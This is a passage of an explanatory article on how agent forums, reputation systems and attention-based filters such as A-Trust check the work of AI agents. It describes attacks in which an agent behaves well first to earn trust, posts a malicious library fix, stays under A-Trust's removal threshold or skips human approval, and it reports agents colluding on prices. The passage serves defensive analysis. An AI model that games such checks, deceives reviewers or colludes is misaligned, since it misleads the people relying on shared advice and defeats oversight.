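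The formula also assumes that an unreliable computer is wrong at a constant rate. A computer that starts to cheat only after passing ten checks still has a credibility of 99.1%, so the server has to keep checking. When a computer fails a check, Sarmenta's method also discards that computer's earlier results. A server can rerun those jobs, but an agent can't always undo an action it took because of a bad post.

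### Behaving well first

BOINC, the software behind many volunteer computing projects, keeps checking computers as they work, using a method called adaptive replication. Its founder, David Anderson, describes the method in *BOINC: A Platform for Volunteer Computing* (2020). The server sends each job given to an unproven computer to a second computer as well, and counts how many of the first computer's results in a row have matched. Once this count, N, passes a threshold, the server duplicates that computer's jobs only with probability 1/N. A wrong result resets the count to zero.

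Suppose the threshold is 10, only duplicated jobs add to the count, and a reliable computer does 1,000 jobs. The server duplicates the first 10. After that, it waits for 10 jobs on average before the next comparison, then 11, then 12, and so on. By the thousandth job it has duplicated about 46, so the jobs have taken about 1,046 runs instead of the 2,000 needed to duplicate every job.

An attacker can exploit this by behaving well first. After 1,000 good results, the chance that the server duplicates the next job is 1 in 46. If the attacker then returns only bad results, the server accepts an average of 45 before it catches one. The attacker can get more bad results accepted for each good one by returning only 10 good results, getting an average of 9 bad ones accepted, and starting again. To stop this, the project has to ban cheats permanently and make new identities hard to obtain.

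Agents' posts are more dangerous than most volunteer jobs because the damage they can do varies so much. An attacker with 1,000 good posts may need only one bad one, such as the malicious library fix, and has a 98% chance of getting it past adaptive replication. A good record can justify skipping checks on low-stakes posts, but the reader should check any post that could expose a company's passwords, however good the record is.

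### Stack Overflow for Agents

In June 2026 Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers, opened a public forum where agents do the checking and earn a reputation for it. Stack Overflow describes how the forum works, and *Stackoverflow for Agents Sofa*, the instruction file that agents load, gives the details.

1. **Search.** Before an agent tries to solve a problem itself, it searches the forum for an existing solution.
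2. **Post.** If there is none and the agent solves the problem, it drafts a post. A "Today I Learned" post explains one problem and its cause, and a "Blueprint" describes a reusable design. An agent that is still stuck can post a question.
3. **Human approval.** The agent shows the draft to the person it works for before publishing it.
4. **Reports.** An agent that applies the advice reports whether it worked and what it had to change. The forum treats this "verification" separately from a vote, which only records an agent's opinion after reading.
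5. **Reputation.** Agents gain reputation by adding useful evidence about other users' posts. Their reports can also raise or lower the reputation of the poster.

Each agent belongs to a person with a Stack Overflow account, which makes it harder for a banned cheat to return. In a later version of the file, Stack Overflow (2026) also gives posts a trust score and counts +60 or more as trusted. It calls trust "a prioritization signal, not a guarantee", and tells agents to look at the votes and reports behind a score.

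This design reduces the burden of volunteering in two ways. The reporting agent was going to apply the advice anyway, so its only extra work is the report. The reputation it gains then offsets part of that work. If reputation offset half of the burden in the earlier example, the chance that none of ten agents checks would fall from 7.7% to 3.6%.

But the forum rewards reports and can't tell whether an agent ran the test. If 95% of posts are good, an agent that always reports "it worked" will be right 95% of the time without testing anything. Stack Overflow forbids posting or verifying just to gain reputation. It could enforce this rule better with Sarmenta's method, by planting posts it knows to be bad and seeing which agents confirm them.

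Honest reports have limits too. Readers who follow the outdated or malicious library fix will report that it worked, because their programs build. A hundred such reports could give either post a high trust score. The first readers also have to act on a post before there are any reports about it. The instruction file partly addresses this with instructions to treat posts as untrusted and to run a command only after understanding it.

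Human approval may be a weaker safeguard than it sounds. InfoQ's *AI Coding Agents Get a Stack Overflow of Their Own* reports that agents cannot publish without review, but according to Stack Overflow's announcement, the instruction file tells the agent to arrange that review. If the forum has no other safeguard, an agent that skips this step can still publish. A person who approves a draft may also check it only for company secrets, without testing the advice.

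### How much checking happens there

Most of the public figures come from the first week. *Today I Learned*, the forum's list of such posts, showed 173 registered agents, 152 posts and 61 votes around 13 June, three days after the launch. About two days later, Stack Overflow showed 275 agents, 242 posts and 191 votes. Both pages averaged less than one vote per post, and neither counted verifications.

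Of the 20 newest posts on the first list, 18 had a score of zero and the other two had a score of one. One person's agents had written nine of the 20. Another ten came from agents whose owners had a reputation of 1, where every new Stack Overflow account starts, so readers could learn little from the link to a human account. The low scores show that the first readers of a new forum have almost no record to judge posts by, but not that agents leave checking to others, because the posts were at most a couple of days old.

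Little later information is available. EconoTimes' *Stack Overflow for Agents Saw Creation Rise Up to 10 Times* (2026), a brief item that gives no source or totals, reports that people were eventually creating agents on the forum at up to ten times the earlier rate, partly because of a ChatGPT plugin. A company post quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) still called the service a beta at the end of October. According to PHP Architect's *My AI Agent Posts to Stack Overflow Now, with Alex Lato*, the notes for a December podcast, agents use "Today I Learned" posts and blueprints more than questions and answers. This affects checking because posting a question invites other agents to respond, but they may never read a finished lesson.

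A developer's blog post, *Stack Overflow Built a Platform for AI Agents*, makes the main technical criticism, which is that agents can wrongly believe that something worked. This makes their reports weaker evidence than the test results and build records that AI companies can collect from their own tools. The post leaves open whether many reports could make up for this. More reports would cancel out random mistakes but wouldn't correct a mistake that most agents make.

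The same post reports that Stack Overflow's announcement on its own discussion site had a score of −48 and that all twelve replies were critical. Users asked how the service would make money and pointed out that the company's terms of use banned AI agents. The author runs coding agents daily and still considers the underlying problem real, having watched one agent spend fifteen minutes on a fault that somebody had solved three weeks earlier.

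### A smaller project and a company version

Mozilla.ai is developing an open-source alternative, introduced in the blog post *cq*. An agent queries a shared store before it starts unfamiliar work. If it discovers something new, it proposes an entry, which a person can review on a separate screen. Other agents later confirm that the entry works or flag it as out of date. Flagging matters for advice like the library fix, which was correct when the agent posted it.

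Mozilla.ai plans to give more weight to cq entries that several agents have confirmed in different codebases. This tests the advice under different conditions, but agents built on the same model may still misread the results in the same way. A team can run cq on its own machines and share entries only among its own agents. The blog post describes an early working version and gives no figures on use or accuracy.

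Stack Overflow also sells a private product, Stack Internal, that assigns some checks to particular people. 商傳媒's *Stack Overflow強化平台 助AI代理判讀企業知識可信度* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes an update that gives each piece of company knowledge a trust score based on its source, age, expertise, agreement with other material and confirmation by people. When an agent needs a human check, the software identifies a suitable expert and messages them. Because the job goes to one named person, nobody can assume that a colleague will do it. But the expert's time is limited, and the company still has to decide what is worth checking. An analyst quoted in the report warns that imported chat threads may contain guesses, mistakes and sensitive information.

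### Scoring messages as they arrive

Reports and reputations build up only after agents have acted on posts. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, A-Trust, that instead scores each message before the receiving agent reads it. A-Trust uses a language model's attention, the weights that determine how much each part of a text influences what the model does next. Many components called heads calculate these weights in parallel.

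The researchers assembled more than 20,000 messages. Most were faulty in exactly one of six ways: false, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written. Faulty messages tended to receive more attention than good ones, and different faults activated different attention heads. For each fault, they trained a simple classifier to recognise its pattern. The model that reads the messages can be separate from the agents, so the method also works for agents whose internal workings are hidden.

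In teams of four to six agents under four kinds of attack, A-Trust caught 77% to 90% of bad messages. It flagged 7% to 10% of messages when nobody was attacking. A language model asked to rate the messages caught 50% to 68% of the bad ones and took 11.7 seconds per message, while A-Trust took 0.4 seconds.

One attack rewrote messages to make a team refuse its task. A-Trust cut this attack's success rate from 94.6% to 23.5% on physics questions in teams where every agent could message every other. Under three other attacks, which inserted errors, the same teams answered 64% to 75% of questions wrong without A-Trust and 47% to 49% wrong with it, compared with 43% when there was no attack. When there was no attack, A-Trust's false alarms raised teams' error rates by 0.8 to 4.1 percentage points.

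The method is weakest at judging whether a message is true, which matters most to a reader. On the researchers' own test messages, the classifier for false statements caught 91% of the false ones but also flagged 33% of the others. The system therefore has a second model search the web in uncertain cases, which brings back the work of checking content.

The system also keeps a record of each agent and removes any agent that has had more than 80% of its messages flagged over the last 20 tasks. This removed every attacker and no honest agents in the tests, but the attackers in those tests attacked constantly. With a catch rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 8%, an agent that lied half the time would have about 44% of its messages flagged and would almost never be removed. An agent that behaved well first could send at least 17 bad messages before the rule applied, if it sent one per task.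 He and colleagues discuss this attack and expect the message filter to stop most of the bad messages, but did not test this.

### Giving the job to a particular agent

A group can avoid the volunteer's dilemma by deciding in advance who checks. In Anthropic's search for security flaws, the 45 agents had instructions to review one another's findings, and a separate arbiter made the final decisions.

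The swarm of Mythos Preview agents found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21. The gap was smaller in the core code, the only part the independent agents had instructions to search. There the swarm found roughly 5 flaws per million tokens and the independent agents roughly 3, which Anthropic considers comparable. The choice of model made a larger difference, since a swarm of Opus 4.8 agents found only 41 flaws.

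The swarm missed 9 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found. Reviewers and arbiters can reject false reports, but they can't evaluate a flaw that nobody has reported. Some of the swarm's advantage may also have come from specialisation, because its agents built their own tools and concentrated on particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic gives no results for a swarm without peer review, and doesn't say how many findings the reviewers or the arbiter rejected, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the checking contributed.

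A separate arbiter may also be better because agents that review one another could learn to approve one another's work. In a pricing game that Anthropic ran, each agent in a group of three to eight was supposed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct communication, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. The game didn't involve reviews, but agents that need one another's approval would have a similar reason to cooperate, while an arbiter with no findings of its own would not.
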